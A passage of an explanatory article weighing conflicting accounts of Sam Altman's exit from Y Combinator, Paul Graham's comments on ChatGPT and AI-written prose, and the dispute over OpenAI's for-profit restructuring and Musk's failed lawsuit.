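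The accounts conflict over what Graham knew. According to The New Yorker, partners brought their complaints to him by 2018, before the frank conversation. Graham says a partner told him about the discontent only after Altman had resigned, and that it surprised him because Altman had said everyone was happy. If so, the discontent cannot have been Graham's reason for acting, but his denial is hard to accept if the magazine is right. Both accounts can be fully true only if the earlier complaints were about something else, or if Graham did not take them as a sign of wider unhappiness.

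Messages from 2018 could settle this disagreement. Farrow and Marantz mention "contemporaneous materials" but quote none in their passage on YC. Without them, readers have to weigh the accounts of several unnamed people against one named person's account of his own conduct. The three press reports may not be independent, because the same partners could have spoken to more than one of the journalists. Still, Farrow and Marantz had talked to several founders and partners and had documents to check their statements against, so it would be unreasonable to treat their account as gossip.

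YC owns part of OpenAI and Graham had personally backed Altman to run YC, which weakens his defenders' argument that he and Livingston, being rich and independent, would have no reason to protect someone they had fired for dishonesty. Graham's critics make the subtler complaint that his statements may all be literally true and still mislead. The remark about legal power is a fair example. The 2024 statement is harder to judge, because it left out the partners' unhappiness, which Graham says he had known about since some time after the resignation. He had no need to mention it if he learned of it only then, since it had no bearing on why YC acted, but he left out something essential if he knew earlier.

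Most likely, Altman's work at OpenAI forced the decision and some partners were also unhappy with him and glad to see him go. The public evidence does not show how much their unhappiness influenced Graham and Livingston.

### What Graham has not said about Altman's honesty

A month after the profile appeared, Altman testified in Musk v. Altman. Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I think so." The lawyer also raised accusations from people at companies where Altman had worked before OpenAI, The Mendocino Voice reported. When the lawyer tried to bring up the New Yorker profile, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. Neither report describes any testimony about how Altman left YC.

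Altman had told Farrow and Marantz that some of the criticism he receives comes from his tendency, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". He was talking about OpenAI, but the trait could also explain why, as YC's president, he told its founders that all the partners were happy, though it would not make what he told them any more accurate.

Gruber thought that Graham, in his April posts, was "dancing around the core question" of whether people can trust Altman. Graham denied in the posts that YC had removed Altman but did not say that Altman was honest. Gruber argued that a clear endorsement from Graham would carry "tremendous weight", and he found its absence conspicuous.

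Gruber is right about the posts, but they are weak evidence of Graham's private opinion. Graham said he was correcting a story about his own actions, and he had little need to vouch for anyone else while doing that. He also volunteered that he had once thought Altman might be lying to him, which would be odd to publish if he were determined to defend Altman. He then played this down by adding that YC's presidents generally tell the founders what Altman told them.

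## What Graham has said about OpenAI's products and its turn to profit

Graham has written more about what AI does for startups and writers than about OpenAI. He thinks AI has solved a surprising number of real problems, but that people lose something when they let it write for them.

### ChatGPT's first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free testing in November 2022. Around the turn of the year, Graham remarked that screenshots of it had suddenly crowded his social media feed. "They've become a media type, like jpgs and videos," he wrote, as quoted in Benzinga's *When Paul Graham Said Microsoft Challenging Google With ChatGPT Was More Surprising* (2023). His remark was more about how widely people were sharing ChatGPT's answers than about whether the answers were right.

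Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, was then preparing to use ChatGPT in its search engine, Bing, to compete with Google. Graham found this more surprising than a "100-year pandemic or a European war". His remark concerned OpenAI only as Microsoft's supplier. The quoted words express surprise but no clear disapproval, though Benzinga calls the comment a dig at Microsoft. He probably meant that pandemics and wars have happened before, whereas hardly anyone expected Bing to seriously challenge Google.

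### What people lose when AI writes for them

In January 2023 Graham also warned that if ChatGPT saves people from writing, it can keep them from "having the ideas that writing engenders". On this view, people find out what they think, and where it doesn't make sense, by trying to put it into sentences. "Even bad writing must force the writer to think," he wrote, if only in a confused way. People who have ChatGPT write for them miss that thinking, even if it produces a better page than they would have.

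The argument applies to any program that writes, and OpenAI's was just the most widely tried. It is stronger for some kinds of writing than for others. A founder loses very little by having ChatGPT draft a note to the landlord, but may never notice that a business plan it drafted makes no sense.

In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on 26 May 2026, Graham complained about emails written by AI. He said many founders now wrote to him in "a hard-hitting journalistic style", and he could tell it was AI because no founder used to write that way. He had never knowingly finished reading an email signed by a person but written by AI, because "it feels like being lied to". He also thought less of the senders, who either could not write well unaided or believed they could not. He did not mention OpenAI or any other company.

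Such judgments can go wrong. In April 2024 Graham suggested that the word "delve" was a sign of bad writing. Other people were treating it as a sign of ChatGPT, because it appeared 10 to 100 times more often in articles on the medical research site PubMed than it had a few years before. Nigerians on Twitter took offence, since formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary. Willison found some merit in the journalist Alex Hern's theory that ChatGPT's use of "delve" is connected to Nigerian English. Companies like OpenAI often hire people in countries such as Nigeria to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers these workers prefer, so the model may pick up their English.

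Graham had better evidence in 2026 than a single word, because he has read founders' emails for two decades and was describing a change across many of them. But he can only catch the AI-written emails that sound like AI, and he may have read many others to the end without noticing.

### A solution that its users found problems for

Graham's most favourable remark about the technology dates from August 2023, when he called AI "the exact opposite of a solution in search of a problem", meaning a clever technology that nobody needs. Mollman (2023), in *Paul Graham calls A.I. ‘the exact opposite of a solution in search*, reports that Graham had noticed experts from many fields in the YC batch at the time using AI on problems that their colleagues had long known about but could not quite solve. He described AI as "the missing piece in a large number of important, almost-completed puzzles". For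 this reason, he did not think so many founders had turned to AI at once out of fashion or opportunism.

He gave no examples in the post. When somebody replied that procurement and supply chains badly needed this, he answered that two startups he had met that day were working on it. His evidence showed that people in many fields had found something to try, but it was weaker evidence that they had succeeded, because companies in a YC batch are very young and YC had picked them for their promise.

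Graham was talking about AI in general, but OpenAI itself had started out much like the companies that people use the old phrase to mock. Brockman said in May 2023 that the usual rule is to start from a problem, "not a technology in search of the solution". OpenAI's leaders had spent months listing possible uses for GPT-3 and GPT-4, such as medical or legal ones. In the end they ignored the rule, on the theory that every business depends on language and would find its own uses for the models.

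Altman said more bluntly that month that "OpenAI went against all of the YC advice." It took four and a half years to launch a product, needed more capital than any other startup in Silicon Valley's history, and had no idea who its customers would be. In a 2009 remark that Willison also collected, Graham advised launching as soon as a product had "a quantum of utility", meaning that at least some users would be excited to hear about it.

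Graham's post is consistent with all this, because he added that AI solved "far more problems than its developers even knew existed". The developers built something general, and people who knew procurement or medicine found uses for it. Most startups would run out of money long before anybody found a use for such a product. OpenAI could wait only because donors, and later investors, funded it.

### Graham's silence on the for-profit company

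Graham has said much less about how OpenAI is run. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid in his communications". O'Brien (2023) covered the dismissal for the Associated Press the next day in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, and quoted Graham's praise of Altman from 2014.

Graham does not appear to have said publicly whether OpenAI was right to create its for-profit subsidiary, restructure in 2025 or fight Musk's lawsuit. In his May 2024 statement, he mentions the subsidiary only as a reason for Altman to choose one job. Livingston came closer to giving an opinion when she said on her podcast that donations could never have paid for the computing power OpenAI needed, but she was speaking for herself.

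She was one of the donors OpenAI named in 2015, and Graham was not. Two other donors made their positions much clearer. Reid Hoffman's foundation donated to the nonprofit and then invested $50 million in the for-profit arm. Hoffman also sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023 and co-founded a for-profit rival, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. He evidently did not object in principle to investors paying for AI research. Musk, who gave the nonprofit far more than Hoffman did, sued OpenAI.

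### The case for taking investors' money

OpenAI's main argument is that no charity could have raised enough money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) supports this with notes Brockman kept in 2017. In an entry dated 6 November, he estimated that the laboratory would need at most $150 million for 2018. Donors gave about a third of that in 2018, and by the end of 2021 they had still given less than $150 million in total. OpenAI's leaders also told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion, about 75 times the donors' total.

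Musk didn't believe donors would ever supply $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, he said they would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure. He hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash himself, and complained that OpenAI's website listed people who had contributed nothing.

OpenAI designed the capped-profit subsidiary to attract investors while keeping the charity. Platformer compares the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation's ownership of the corporation that makes the Firefox browser.

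Money was only one of the reasons. Brockman wrote in the same entry that more dollars would not make the laboratory move faster "right now", so it was not yet short of money. He and Sutskever had already concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp", their term for a public benefit corporation. According to Brockman's notes, Altman cared most about the two of them being motivated, and thought they should work out the alternative if the nonprofit would not make them happy. Yet Brockman ranked a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second on his list of options, ahead of quitting. More generous donors might therefore have kept OpenAI a charity for longer, though probably not until it needed $10 billion.

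### The case against it

The objection is that OpenAI's founders had promised donors and the public a charity. At the launch they said that OpenAI would not have to earn a financial return. In 2017 Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. People who give to a charity don't ask for shares, because they expect that nobody else will get them either. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes Musk's complaint to the jury that he had given "$38 million of essentially free funding" and that the defendants had used it to create an $800 billion company.

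Brockman's notes also support this side. He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was worried about accepting Musk's demand to commit to the nonprofit and then going back on it, and that he and Sutskever never accepted the demand. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that they lied to Musk, but a weaker one to the charge that they converted without him, because OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary 16 months later. Musk had left by then, and OpenAI says he supported its plan to raise billions as he was leaving.

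Musk's lawyers said in a court filing that, on a September 2017 call, he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. Fuller notes of the call show him asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something", though he added that the nonprofit should continue in some form. OpenAI says the talks collapsed because he wanted full control. According to the company, he also said he needed a majority of the equity, partly because he hoped to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

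Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit, but the longer version weakens Musk's claim that he wanted only a charity. Even if Musk privately agreed to a for-profit company in 2017, OpenAI was still bound by what its founders had told the other donors and the public.

The 2019 and 2025 changes also need different defences. Under the 2019 capped-profit structure, any profit above the investors' limit belonged to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, an investor who put in $50 million could receive at most $5 billion. The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock. The nonprofit kept control and received shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026, but it gave up its claim to profits above the caps.

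The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit before the conversion. He estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and possibly over $500 billion, though he concedes that it still has a great deal of equity. He leaves the full calculation to others. The result depends heavily on how profitable one expects OpenAI to be, because the caps on investors' returns would have mattered only if the company became enormously profitable.

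Other opponents thought no price could justify reducing the nonprofit's power over the company. They believed the charity existed to govern a dangerous technology, and that a rich foundation with less power would not serve that purpose. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI partly gave way and dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control.

The need for capital is a good reason for creating the 2019 subsidiary but a less convincing one for removing the caps, because OpenAI had already raised tens of billions of dollars with them in place. Investors generally prefer a simpler structure, as Fortune (2024) noted, and some had reportedly secured the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure. So OpenAI might have lost some of that money by keeping the caps, but only because it had agreed to those terms.

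### Musk's lawsuit and the verdict

Musk filed the suit in August 2024, accusing OpenAI of breaching an agreement to operate as a nonprofit. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, his side also argued that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. "The defendants in this case stole a charity," his lawyer told the jury. Musk wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again and to pay damages, which Legum puts at $134 billion and Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts at $150 billion.

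OpenAI argued that it could not have built advanced AI on a charity's budget and that Musk had once supported a commercial structure. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case.

The law sets a deadline for bringing a claim, partly because memories fade and people make plans assuming nobody will sue. Altman had told Musk about the for-profit company more than five years before the suit, and Musk had been discussing possible structures with OpenAI's founders since 2017.

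The jurors decided the case on the deadline for suing, so they did not settle whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise to keep it a charity. Musk had also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name on the public's behalf. The attorney general's office refused in 2025, noting that Musk appeared to have a financial interest in OpenAI's assets through his AI company, xAI.
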